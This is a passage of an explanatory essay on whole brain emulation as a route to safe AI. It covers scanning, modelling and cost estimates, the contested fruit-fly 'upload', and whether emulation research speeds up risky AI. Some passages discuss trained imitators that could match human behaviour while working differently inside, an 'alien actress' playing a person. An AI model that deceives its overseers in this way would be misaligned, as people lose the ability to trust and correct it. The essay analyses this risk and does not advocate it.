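# Whole brain emulation as a route to safe AI, and as work for neuroscientists

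## What is whole brain emulation, and why might it make AI safer?

Whole brain emulation (WBE), often called "uploading", is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, work out from the scan how each part behaves, and run a model of all the parts together on a computer. If the model were faithful enough, it would think and act as the original brain would. Nobody has come close to doing this with a human brain. WBE comes up in discussions of AI safety because software copied from a human brain might start with human values, and nobody knows how to guarantee that in any other kind of software.

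A brain works through neurons, which are cells that send electrical signals and influence one another at junctions called synapses. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presents one for the complete brain of a male fruit fly. A connectome is a snapshot, because neurons and synapses keep changing as an animal learns and remembers, a process neuroscientists call plasticity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people intend and value.

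### The 2008 roadmap

Most later work starts from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It grew out of a workshop the institute held in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007, with specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology. The organisers kept social and economic consequences off the agenda, along with philosophical questions about mind, identity and ethics. They thought those discussions would go better once people knew more about the brain, and expected later workshops to take them up. The roadmap's reasons for caring about emulation are scientific, economic, personal (backup copies of oneself) and philosophical. They do not include AI safety, and they mention AI only as a field that might use partial results.

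Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation mathematically. They model a brain as a state x(t) that changes by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and that produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system with its own state X and rule F *simulates* the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the first only if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states, so that its internal dynamics match as well as its outputs. Brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, so no copy could track its original exactly for long. The roadmap therefore suggests a looser standard, that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy follows a course the original might have taken.

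Building an emulation takes three stages. Technicians first *scan* the brain by preserving it chemically, cutting it into pieces and imaging every piece. Software then *interprets* the images by correcting distortions, tracing the cells, finding the synapses, identifying cell types and estimating the numbers that determine how each part behaves. Finally, a computer *simulates* the brain by running the resulting model with a simulated body and perhaps a simulated environment. The plan rests on the hypothesis that the builders need to know the parts and the local rules by which they change, but not why the whole arrangement produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom qualify this, since somebody has to understand enough to know which data are relevant.

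The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be modelled, from abstract modules of thought at level 1 down to quantum interactions at level 11. In an informal poll on which level emulation would require, the participants' answers centred on levels 4 to 6. Level 4 tracks the firing of individual neurons and the momentary state of their synapses. Level 5 adds the electrical state of cell membranes and their ion channels, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Two participants thought coarser models might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would have to include proteins and their arrangement, at levels 8 or 9. According to the roadmap, whole brain emulation is feasible only if there is scale separation, meaning that at some level the finer detail below stops affecting what happens above.

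A separate scale ranks emulations by how fully they succeed. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning but does not reproduce any particular person. An "individual" emulation keeps most of one person's memories and skills and resembles that person's brain more than any other. The higher levels are emulations that could hold a human job, have conscious experience, or count as the same person, and the roadmap largely leaves these unexamined. The AI safety argument requires at least an individual emulation, and for most purposes one that could also hold a human job.

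### Copying a brain or learning to imitate one

The roadmap describes what researchers now call high-fidelity (hi-fi) emulation, which is built from a detailed scan of one brain's cells and connections. Low-fidelity (lo-fi) emulation instead trains a machine-learning model to reproduce recordings of an animal's or person's behavior, and often of their brain activity at the same time, without copying individual cells.

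A proposal for "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads" shows how this would work. It came from a May 2023 workshop in Oxfordshire run by Foresight Institute, a non-profit that backs early-stage technology. *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (Foresight Institute, 2023) describes the steps. The team would film and record a mouse throughout its life, then use machine learning to infer an artificial neural network that could have produced that behaviour, constrained by the brain's general architecture and wiring. The trained network is the mouse's virtual twin. When the mouse was two years old, the team would set new tasks for it and the twin and compare their reactions. The team would also scan the mouse's connectome to check that the network and brain are functionally equivalent.

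The new tasks would reveal whether a twin had merely memorised the recordings. A twin that passed them would still be only a simulation in the roadmap's sense, so the scan is used to examine internal structure. The scan may not settle whether the twin is more than a simulation, because a wiring map shows which neurons connect but not how each one behaves. Inferring that behaviour from the map is called structure-to-function translation, and hi-fi emulation depends on solving this problem.

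Neuroscientists with no stake in AI safety are also recording brains and training models on the data. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford University plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train a single model on it. A model trained on the combined data of a hundred people would at best be generic in the roadmap's sense, whereas the safety argument usually requires an emulation of a particular person.

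### The argument for safety

The argument has three premises.

1. An accurate emulation of a person inherits that person's values.
2. People can choose whom to emulate, and so can pick someone whose character and judgement they trust.
3. Once the emulation exists, its operators can run many copies of it, or run it faster than a living brain.

If all three premises hold, the world gains powerful software minds with human values, without anyone having to write those values down or train them into a machine. Maria Avramidou of Oxford University made the first premise explicit at a second Foresight workshop, where she said that a successful emulation should share the values of biological humans, which removes the need to specify them at the start (Rao, 2024, *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*).

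*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an online essay from 2025, turns the same thought into an existence proof. Although it is hard to see how a weaker mind could be sure of a stronger one's loyalty, a scanned copy of a person, run faster, would be a stronger mind that cares about what the original cares about. The weak form of the claim is that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original and would not let it come to harm. The strong form is that near-perfect alignment between the two is possible, which the writer expects for some people but not others. The support for both forms is mostly introspection, because the writer is predicting how his or her own copy would behave, and no copy exists to test the prediction.

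Advocates have at least three uses in mind for such minds, and each asks something different of the emulation.

One use of whole brain emulation is alignment research. David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as "davidad", gave the clearest version of this idea in a ten-minute talk at the 2023 workshop. He presented a technical plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue from later that year between Dalrymple, Sandberg, the alignment researcher Lisa Thiergart and an organiser who posts as jacobjacob, explains the appeal. Most plans for a good outcome try either to slow AI down or to make alignment researchers more productive, and Dalrymple's would run the researchers themselves faster. OpenAI's Superalignment project had proposed something similar, an automated alignment scientist, but there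 might be better grounds for trusting a scientist who began as a human than one that began as a language model.

Readers of the dialogue disagreed about whether alignment researchers mainly need more time. One guessed that ordinary alignment researchers could solve the problem in a hundred years, if it has a solution. Another guessed that after a century they would settle on a plausible-sounding answer that kills everyone. Dalrymple added that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. That might not matter if large problems can be broken into pieces small enough to solve without learning, a hypothesis known as factored cognition, but he was unsure whether it is true. He doubted that uploads would save the world even if they could learn and form memories, which was partly why he was no longer pursuing the idea.

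The readers considered a hard case in which an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist is scanned just before the exam and plasticity is switched off in the copy. One thought the copy would probably still do well. Another replied that the medallist had already done most of the figuring-out during months of study, and that a frozen copy of the physicist Edward Witten would know a great deal of string theory but could not write groundbreaking new papers on it. Alignment research looks much more like writing those papers than like taking the exam.

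A more ambitious use is to build a more capable mind from an emulation. A group at the 2024 workshop described entities "aligned by default" with superhuman capabilities, and Rao lists minds that could compete with AGI among the benefits of hi-fi emulation. This is the most demanding use, because the emulation's values have to persist through deliberate changes to the mechanisms that produce them.

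The third use is as a reference for human values, which researchers could question at length while they train another AI system. Foresight Institute mentions emulations as a source of oversight and of new kinds of feedback for training. An emulation used this way would not need to run very fast, and researchers would need few copies of it. But people disagree about values, so an emulation of one person would not be enough, and emulations would be useful here only if researchers could learn something from them that they could not learn by asking living people.

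The 2023 workshop, which brought together thirty researchers, treated this as a case of differential development, or trying to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. It named three conditions for the strategy to be viable: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation considerably, and speeding it up must not create other risks or ethical problems. These conditions concern only timing and side effects, and the strategy assumes that a finished emulation would be safe.

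A year later, in Berkeley, some sixty people expanded the list to four pathways. Hi-fi and lo-fi emulation were two of them. The third was brain–computer interfaces, which link a living brain to a machine, and other ways of enhancing human intelligence, since smarter people might solve alignment. The fourth was "prosocial" AI, which would build findings about empathy and social instinct into ordinary AI systems. The last two don't require copying anyone. According to Rao's record, the participants judged that hi-fi emulation would solve alignment outright, because a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human would be aligned with humans. For lo-fi emulation, they listed a shortage of data and doubts about how it would behave in situations unlike those in the recordings. The hi-fi working group considered its own approach safer than lo-fi emulation.

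### Does human origin make an emulation safe?

The phrase "aligned with humans" is ambiguous. *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, points out that humans are not aligned with one another, so uploads are not aligned with humans or even with other uploads. An emulation inherits one person's values, including that person's grudges and ambitions. At an earlier workshop, summarised in Wiley's *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019), the neuroscientist Randal Koene raised the case of a single bad actor who is uploaded and comes to dominate everyone else.

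The second premise is meant to deal with this through careful choice of whom to emulate, but there may be few people to choose from. Detailed scanning destroys the brain, and one reader of the 2023 dialogue expected the volunteers to be "deeply atypical" and some of them to be dangerous fanatics. Others answered that astronauts and mountaineers accept grave risks for things they care about, and that people who are already dying might volunteer gladly. Both sides have a point, but few people are first-rate alignment researchers of exceptional character who are also willing to die for the attempt.

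Even if the right person steps forward, the copy could still be subtly wrong, most likely in its plasticity. Researchers understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds. They know much less about the molecular machinery that changes it over hours and days, and people are sensitive to small disturbances in that machinery. SSRI antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and a few nights without sleep also do damage. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might talk just like the original on the first day but, after some months, resemble that person on an untested drug. If its values shift along with its mood, the first premise fails without anyone noticing at the time.

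Proponents respond by proposing ways to validate emulations. At the 2024 workshop, Koene argued for ground-truth data sets, biological samples whose workings researchers already know and can check a reconstruction against. Teams would start with simple problems and work up to a model of one particular animal that reproduces a memory that animal had. This is the right kind of test, and success would be strong evidence that emulation can preserve what a brain has learned. It would be much weaker evidence about character, because no experiment on mice can show whether a copied person would stay honest under pressure for a year.

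An emulated person could be under considerable pressure, living without a body, perhaps at many times normal speed, perhaps alongside thousands of copies, and possibly with more power than any human has held. We have no record of how decent people behave in such conditions. Even the essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* grants that running an upload ten thousand times faster than everything around it could drive it insane, and that a copy forced to work without reward might turn on its original. The economist Robin Hanson, who spoke at the 2023 workshop, predicts an economy in which most emulations are copies of the most productive humans and work long hours for subsistence wages. The essay answers that competent operators would avoid such treatment, but safety would then depend partly on the people who run the emulation.

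Hanson's forecast also involves selection. If operators copy whichever emulations work hardest, the traits that make them work hard will become more common over many rounds of copying, whether or not anyone chose those traits. Avramidou's talk used evolutionary theory to make this point about value drift. In her account, the environment determines which traits spread, and people can shape that environment, for instance through the incentives that emulations have to copy themselves or to cooperate with humans. At the 2019 workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has also founded organisations that study existential risk, described a darker version, an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that are not quite human because giving up part of their humanity gave them an advantage. Values can also drift without competition. The 2025 essay predicts that a copy from a single scan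 will move away from its original over time unless it keeps studying that person, and suggests that the alignment probably weakens eventually under most conditions.

The gap-filling objection differs from the others in holding that the emulation may not even begin as a copy. No scanning method captures everything, so builders will be tempted to use machine learning to adjust the unknown parts until the whole behaves sensibly. Dalrymple's plan used AI to fill in parameters, and two projects at the 2023 workshop set out to study how far function can be recovered from incomplete data. But training finds any mechanism that produces the desired behavior, and most of those mechanisms are not human. Each gap filled this way can make the emulation more competent without making it more like the person, and the argument that it is safe because it is a copy then applies to less of the machine.

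Lo-fi emulation is the extreme case, since training supplies nearly all of it. When the organiser of the 2023 dialogue suggested training a large model to predict neural activity instead of text, Thiergart worried that it might match a human's inputs and outputs while working differently inside, and behave unpredictably in new situations. A second participant saw the same danger, but thought brain data somewhat better than words because they carry more information about what generates the behaviour. The 2025 essay discusses a sharper form of the worry, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Running a copy of you gives one sample of what you might do, whereas a trained imitator has to assign probabilities to everything you might do. That is a harder computation, so training may favour something smarter than you that is good at playing you, which Yudkowsky likens to an alien actress. The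 essay proposes making prediction easier, though nobody has shown that this works. The model would get rich data from the person's brain, with older and older data used as training goes on, and would start as an untrained network so that it does not begin far ahead of the person it imitates.

For hi-fi emulation, the main reply is again to test in steps. Researchers could grow a brain organoid, a small cluster of human neurons, and record its activity, then slice and scan it and check whether a model built from the scan predicts the recordings. They could also take an artificial network whose function they know, convert it into realistic-looking neurons, generate a fake scan of it, and check whether their methods recover the original function. One participant in the dialogue used the word "humanish" for a system that looks human but works differently, and expected such experiments to distinguish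 it from a true emulation by showing whether the model's responses have the same causes as the brain's. The participant guessed that the simplest way to fake a great many human traits is to have them. Participants also pointed out that these tests are limited, because an organoid does nothing that would count as behaviour and a fake scan contains only the kinds of detail its makers thought to include.

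Language models raise a different doubt, about whether emulation is worth the trouble. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, imitate people cheaply, and can already answer questions about what people value. A reader of the 2023 dialogue argued that an emulation without plasticity would offer little that GPT-4 did not, and language models have become far more capable since. The proponents' best answer is that a language model learned from what people wrote, and in unfamiliar situations it may extend those patterns in ways no person would. A faithful emulation runs on the mechanism that produced the writing, and we can see how that mechanism tends to behave from billions of living people. This argument depends on how faithful the copy is, so it does not help a lo-fi model much, and it helps a hi-fi one only where the mechanism came from the brain rather than from training.

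## Could a human brain emulation be ready before AGI?

At the present pace, a human brain emulation will very probably not be ready before AGI. The largest brain map finished so far is of a fruit fly, with about 166,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Nobody has yet emulated any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons whose connectome dates from 1986. Of the three stages in the 2008 roadmap, the first, scanning, mainly needs money and machines. For the last, simulation, computers large enough to run a crude model of a human brain already exist. The middle stage, working out from a scan how each part behaves, still needs a lot of new science.

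### Scanning

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of a complete mouse connectome, as the physician Max Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years, which would cost $200–300 million. Software would trace the neurons through the images, and paying people to correct its mistakes would cost another $7–21 billion.

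That comes to 100 microscope-years for one mouse. A human brain is roughly 2,400 times larger, so the same method would need about 240,000 microscope-years, or 24,000 microscopes working for a decade. At the mouse project's rates, imaging would cost $480–720 billion. The cost of correction depends more on the number of neurons, which is about 1,200 times greater in a human, so it would be $8–25 trillion.

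The correction figure is already out of date. According to Schons, PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing tool from Google Research, reduces the human work about eightyfold, which would still leave a cost of $100 billion or more for a human brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that reconstructing one neuron cost $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. For a human connectome to cost a billion dollars, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent.

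The main alternative to electron microscopy is expansion microscopy. Technicians soak preserved tissue in a gel that expands it up to about twentyfold in each direction, which makes the synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. They can also attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins, most of which don't show up in electron microscope images.

Estimates of how long it would take to image a human brain vary widely. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple considered elevenfold expansion, which would swell the tissue to about 1.9 cubic metres. A light-sheet microscope images about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second, so the job would take some six million microscope-years. Finishing in ten years would require 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, which would cost $120 billion before staff and research. A newer method called LICONN has imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre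 in 6.5 hours, which implies about 900,000 microscope-years for a whole brain. If engineers could combine LICONN's resolution with the speed of the fastest light-sheet systems, the total might fall to 16,000 microscope-years.

All these figures are projections, because nobody has imaged even a whole mouse brain finely enough to trace its synapses. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. A human sample of similar size contains about 16,000 identified cells, of which people have fully checked 104. Storage is another problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain would require 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes, although new compression methods can shrink such data up to 128-fold.

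### Working out what the parts do

Recording every neuron in a living brain would avoid the need to translate structure into function, but no one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, half of a worm's neurons and about 1% of a mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future, so anyone building a human emulation will have to work from the scan.

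Simulating neurons looks feasible for events lasting milliseconds. Biologists have known the equations for a neuron's electrical signals for decades, and they can stimulate a cell, record its response, adjust the model and try again on the same cell. Biologists still disagree about how much detail each simulated neuron needs.

Plasticity is much harder, because it happens over hours, days and weeks and involves the cell making new proteins. Imaging a synapse in full molecular detail requires killing the tissue, so researchers cannot watch the synapse change. They have fitted mathematical rules for plasticity to particular patterns of stimulation in the laboratory, but nobody knows whether these rules hold during ordinary brain activity. Most large brain models leave learning out. Researchers have made some progress on small circuits. Google Research describes a September 2026 study of the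 elephantnose fish that combined a partial connectome with other data to explain how one part of the hindbrain learns.

Dalrymple's technical plan starts with an argument that a scan could ignore most of a cell's interior. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond faster still, too fast for chemicals to diffuse further than across a synapse. Everything else in fast thought must be electrical, and voltages exist only across membranes. The scan would still have to distinguish between membranes, because they contain dozens of kinds of protein that respond to different signals at different speeds, and the density of these proteins at a synapse may store part of what a person has learned.

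The plan therefore calls for labelling many membrane proteins at once, either by washing one set of fluorescent tags out and another in, or by building multicoloured tags. Dalrymple put the chance that these proteins would be a serious obstacle at about 70%. He put the chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be one at about 30%. Thiergart pointed out that glia can affect synapses and the speed of signals. If the proteins could be predicted from the shapes of cells and synapses, X-ray machines could do the whole scan with equipment costing about $3 billion. Testing this requires labelling the proteins first, at least in samples.

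A reader of the dialogue found a gap in the argument from speed, which rules out protein circuits inside the neuron. Learning is slow, and in worms some of it happens in those circuits. A wiring map can also miss signals between neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of worm neurons. The signals often departed from the routes the connectome predicted, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses.

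### Running one emulation

Memory largely determines the size of the computer. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes for each simulated neuron, so 86 billion neurons need roughly 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so an emulation would need 16,000 to 32,000 of them. Schons's estimate of 20,000 falls within that range. Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour, 200 times as much as a professional who charges $200 an hour.

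Running the emulation faster would improve the ratio, up to a point. The model has to update every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and the chips must exchange results before each new update. At ten times human speed, they would have ten microseconds per update, which isn't enough even for the arithmetic, so a machine of this size could plausibly reach about five times human speed at most. At that speed, an hour of thought would cost $8,000, and the century of alignment research that one reader of the dialogue hoped for would take twenty years.

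Nobody has come near these speeds. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips, running 120 times slower than real time. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses.

### Worms, flies and an "upload"

Work on the worm *C. elegans* shows that a wiring map alone achieves little. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl but not learn or find its way by smell. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm adds some sensation and a realistic zigzag movement. Part of the difficulty is that a real worm bends and twists so much as it crawls that software loses track of its neurons.

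Recent work on fruit flies has been more successful. In 2024 a consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, about 140,000 neurons, and a team led by Philip Shiu built a working model from it. Every neuron followed the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing at a threshold, and the number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as in real flies. This is impressive for such a crude model, but as Schons notes, most of the virtual brain was silent, and the model did not fly, court or learn.

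On 8 March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had gone much further. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", without explaining how the company measured this. An accompanying video showed a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to groom and then eating.

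Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), posted two days later, gives a more modest account. The team had connected Shiu's brain model to an existing model of the fly's visual system and a virtual body that also already existed. Every 15 milliseconds, simulated sugar or dust activated sensory neurons in the brain model. The software then read the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body (a real fly has over a thousand) and used it to choose a speed, a turn or an action such as grooming. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate flies, moved the legs. The engineers set the links between brain and body by hand, and the visual activity on display had little effect on behaviour.

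Neuroscientists objected that viewers could not tell what the brain model contributed. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains that a body that can already walk will turn even badly timed signals into steps. The non-profit wanted evidence from inside the model, such as an internal compass that behaves like a fly's and the memories of one individual. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network attached to that body might walk. Shiu conceded that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

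Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tested the objection experimentally in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body, with signals from the legs randomly assigned to the worm's sensory neurons. They then trained a separate network to convert the worm's motor signals into leg movements, rewarding it for matching recordings of real flies. The hybrid walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. Eon's engineers instead chose the links between brain and body by hand, but the experiment still shows that lifelike walking is very weak evidence of a faithful brain model.

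In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the male fly's map in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It took 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can now follow signals all the way to the motor neurons. Within days, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind them and found that most of the demos he could check did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned a single music track and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, the software trained around the connectome was so flexible that the connectome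 hardly mattered.

Work on larval zebrafish is less showy but may matter more for emulation. Google Research and its partners have released a preliminary dataset that combines whole-brain activity and wiring from the same fish. Researchers need both to learn how one predicts the other. In mice, detailed models still cover only parts of the brain, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex.

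Lo-fi emulation is at an even earlier stage. The Stanford project announced in November 2026 has yet to collect most of its data, which will average about 140 hours per person. It will use magnetic recordings and MRI that tracks blood flow, neither of which can pick out individual neurons. At the scale of single cells, networks trained on recordings from 284 worms in a 2024 study could predict the worms' neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. A lo-fi model of a person might well arrive before a hi-fi one, but nobody has shown that such methods can capture a mouse's habits, let alone a person's values.

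### The forecasts

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Wellcome Trust | Mouse connectome after up to 17 years' work | 20 electron microscopes, with people correcting the tracing |
| 2023 | Dalrymple | Human uploads before 2040 | Unlimited funding; the uploads probably cannot learn |
| 2026 | Schons | Fly or larval fish emulation in three to eight years | About $100 million and better data |
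| 2026 | Schons | Mouse emulation in the 2030s | About $1 billion, after success with a smaller brain; could slip ten years |
| 2026 | Schons | Human emulation by the late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars; a generic brain; could slip 20 to 50 years |

Sandberg's median for human emulation is 2064, later than any of these. In 2023 Robert McIntyre, who works on brain preservation, gave a figure of five years, which would mean 2028. By that year, a US government programme aims to have scanned only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain.

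Few of these dates have arrived, but predictions about smaller steps have a mixed record. Thiergart observed in 2023 that emulating the worm was taking longer than experts had predicted, after more than ten years of attempts. Schons reported that the team behind the combined zebrafish dataset expected a full connectome in 2026, and in September Google Research still described the fully checked map as upcoming. The Wellcome estimate, by contrast, was too pessimistic. Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and $100 million, thanks to automated tracing and expansion microscopy. However, the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, cites researchers who expect it to take another 10 to 15 years.

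Schons's forecast for human brain emulation is the most relevant to AI safety. However, it is for a generic brain, and he regards copying a particular person as a further, more speculative step.

Even on that forecast, emulation would come first only if AGI did not arrive for another two decades. Schons took up the subject mainly because he hoped it would help limit the risks of advanced AI, but the speed of AI development has since made him less sure that emulation would help.

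### If AGI comes first

Faster AI would also speed up emulation, though unevenly. Dalrymple ranked the steps by how soon AI could take them over. Image analysis came first, because deep learning had been accelerating it since 2017, followed by modelling the neurons' dynamics, steering the microscopes more efficiently and designing new ones. Manufacturing and maintaining the microscopes came last. Schons doubts that gains at individual steps will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent stages, many of them limited by chemistry.

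Even if an AGI could do all the digital work instantly, laboratory-grown neurons would still take one to three months to mature before anyone could measure how their synapses change. The team would then have to scan at least one mouse and check that its emulation kept behaving like a mouse, because a human scan that missed an important protein could not be repeated on the same brain. The team would process the human brain in about 1.2 million blocks, each needing several days of swelling, staining and imaging. With some $10 billion of equipment and no failures, all this might take six months. A year or more is more likely, because behaviour that develops over months takes months to check.

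By then, AGI could already do nearly all the work of an emulated researcher with far less computing power. The 20,000 chips needed to emulate one person could instead run more than a thousand copies of a large language model. Training a smaller network to imitate the emulation might reduce the number of chips needed, but the doubts about lo-fi copies would apply to that network too.

Emulated researchers might still be worth the money on problems where nobody can measure success and a trusted human's judgement matters most, though living researchers can supply that judgement now for a small fraction of the cost. An emulation used as a reference for human values would need fewer copies, so cost matters less, but it would have to be ready before developers settled the values of the AI systems that came first. Building a more capable mind from an emulation would take even longer. Either use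 probably requires the world to stop developing more powerful AI for a year or more after AGI while the scanning and testing go on.

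## Would faster emulation research lower the risk from AI or raise it?

With funding near today's level, faster emulation research would probably change the risk from AI very little. A much larger effort would more likely raise the risk than lower it, because AI developers could use its findings long before anyone had a working human emulation. The most plausible exception is research that maps the brain circuits behind human drives.

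### Why the order might matter

People can rarely stop a useful technology from arriving, but they can often influence which of two technologies arrives first. Differential development is the strategy of using that influence to get protective technologies early. Emulated people who arrived after AGI would be too late to take part in the important decisions. The strategy fails if speeding up the protective technology speeds up the dangerous one just as much, and most of the disagreement about emulation is over whether faster emulation research would speed up AGI that much.

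Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) thought emulation itself would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They were less sure that scanning brains before fully understanding them would be safer. They tentatively favoured open science and open-source software, provided that operators can keep the computers running the emulations secure. If computers are hopelessly insecure, openness might make emulation more dangerous.

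In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom raised two problems with pushing for emulation as a way to make AI safer. First, the push might produce brain-inspired AI instead of emulations, since partial knowledge of the brain could be enough to build it. Such AI might be less safe than AI designed from scratch, because its builders could copy mechanisms they did not understand. Second, the arrival of emulations would be a risky transition, and the world would still have to go through another when AGI arrived.

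To illustrate the second problem with invented numbers, suppose AGI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if it came first, and the arrival of emulations would carry a 10% risk. Emulation first is then safer only if emulated people can reduce the later risk from AGI to below about 11%, roughly half of the original 20%.

Sandberg was less worried about by-products. At the 2019 workshop that Wiley summarised, he and Koene concluded that emulation research might not help AI research very much. Discovering the algorithms behind intelligence would speed up AI, but emulation need not require understanding them.

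That is only true if engineers can copy a brain without understanding it. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that they can. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he points out that a connectome leaves out much of what is in a brain and that simulating everything inside every cell is hopeless. Researchers would have to work out which details matter, and by then they would probably know enough to build brain-like AGI. AGI builders could also use artificial components in place of parts of the brain they didn't understand, while an emulation would need the real mechanism.

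### The argument from partial emulations

In 2026 a critic used this worry to argue against the whole field of emulation research. The critic thinks that a true human emulation would be very good for the world and worth its considerable risks, but that research towards one is harmful by default because of what it would produce along the way.

Partial brain emulations are software that captures some of what makes brains capable without reproducing a whole person. They need not speak or think, so an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count. The critic is equally worried about the tools and methods for making one. Some parts of the brain are much harder to scan and model than others, so researchers will learn to emulate the easier parts years earlier. A project that makes real progress will therefore spend a long time able to emulate much of a brain but not a person.

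During that time, AI developers could take whatever worked and train it to do something useful. They wouldn't need the result to be human, so they could fill the gaps with machine learning. Some organisations are already looking for such material. Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, wants to collect brain data to help discover what one of its neuroscientists calls the brain's "core algorithm".

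The safety benefit, by contrast, would come only at the end of the research. The critic argues that an emulation that could not learn would add little to what language models already offer, and that one that could learn but lacked some of the mechanisms behind human decency might not be safe to run at all. Overall, the critic thinks solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad.

Whether an emulation effort is worthwhile depends on its chance of success, p, the value of success, V, and the harm done if it stalls, H. It is worthwhile on average only if pV is greater than (1 − p)H, which means that p must exceed H/(V + H). If success would do as much good as a stall would do harm, the effort needs a better than even chance. If success would do ten times as much good, it needs about 9%, and if a hundred times, about 1%. These ratios are only illustrations, since nobody has measured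 V or H. But a human emulation will very probably not be ready before AGI, so supporters need to believe either that success would do vastly more good than a stall would do harm, or that H is close to zero.

The critic rejects three obvious ways to avoid the harm. A project could keep its partial results secret, but it would have to do so for many years while employing many specialists. A project could copy brains without trying to understand them, but tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. A project could leave out plasticity, but that would also remove most of the benefit.

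Others have suggested starting with flies and mice, since an emulated mouse would not take over the world. The critic replies that somebody else could enlarge the mouse's cortex and train it. This is possible, but there is little sign of it so far. In the hybrid of worm brain and fly body, for example, the trained network controlled the body almost entirely by itself. A working copy of a brain also would not automatically explain how the brain works, just as developers can read every internal signal in a language model and still cannot say how it thinks.

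The critic has a better argument about capability. If an emulated person could do something decisive that existing AI cannot, then brains have abilities that AI companies have not reproduced, and a team about to finish an emulation must already know how to put much of that ability into a computer. This is a serious problem for using emulations as super-researchers or as the starting point for a superhuman mind. It is less of a problem for using an emulation as a reference for human values, because that emulation would not need to outperform AI.

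The critic allows several exceptions:

- An emulation of the brain's electrical activity alone, without learning, might turn out to be both easy and useful.
- AI developers might find partial emulations harder to exploit than the critic expects.
- Some lines of work, especially connectomics that does not try to uncover the brain's learning algorithm, might do more good than harm.
- Another group might discover the dangerous algorithms first but not yet have built a dangerous AI, so that an emulation project would have little left to give away and could reasonably race to finish.

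The argument also conflicts with Eckersley and Sandberg's tentative support for openness. Publishing everything might make finished emulations safer, but it would give AI developers every partial result as soon as researchers produced it.

### Byrnes's case for mapping the brain

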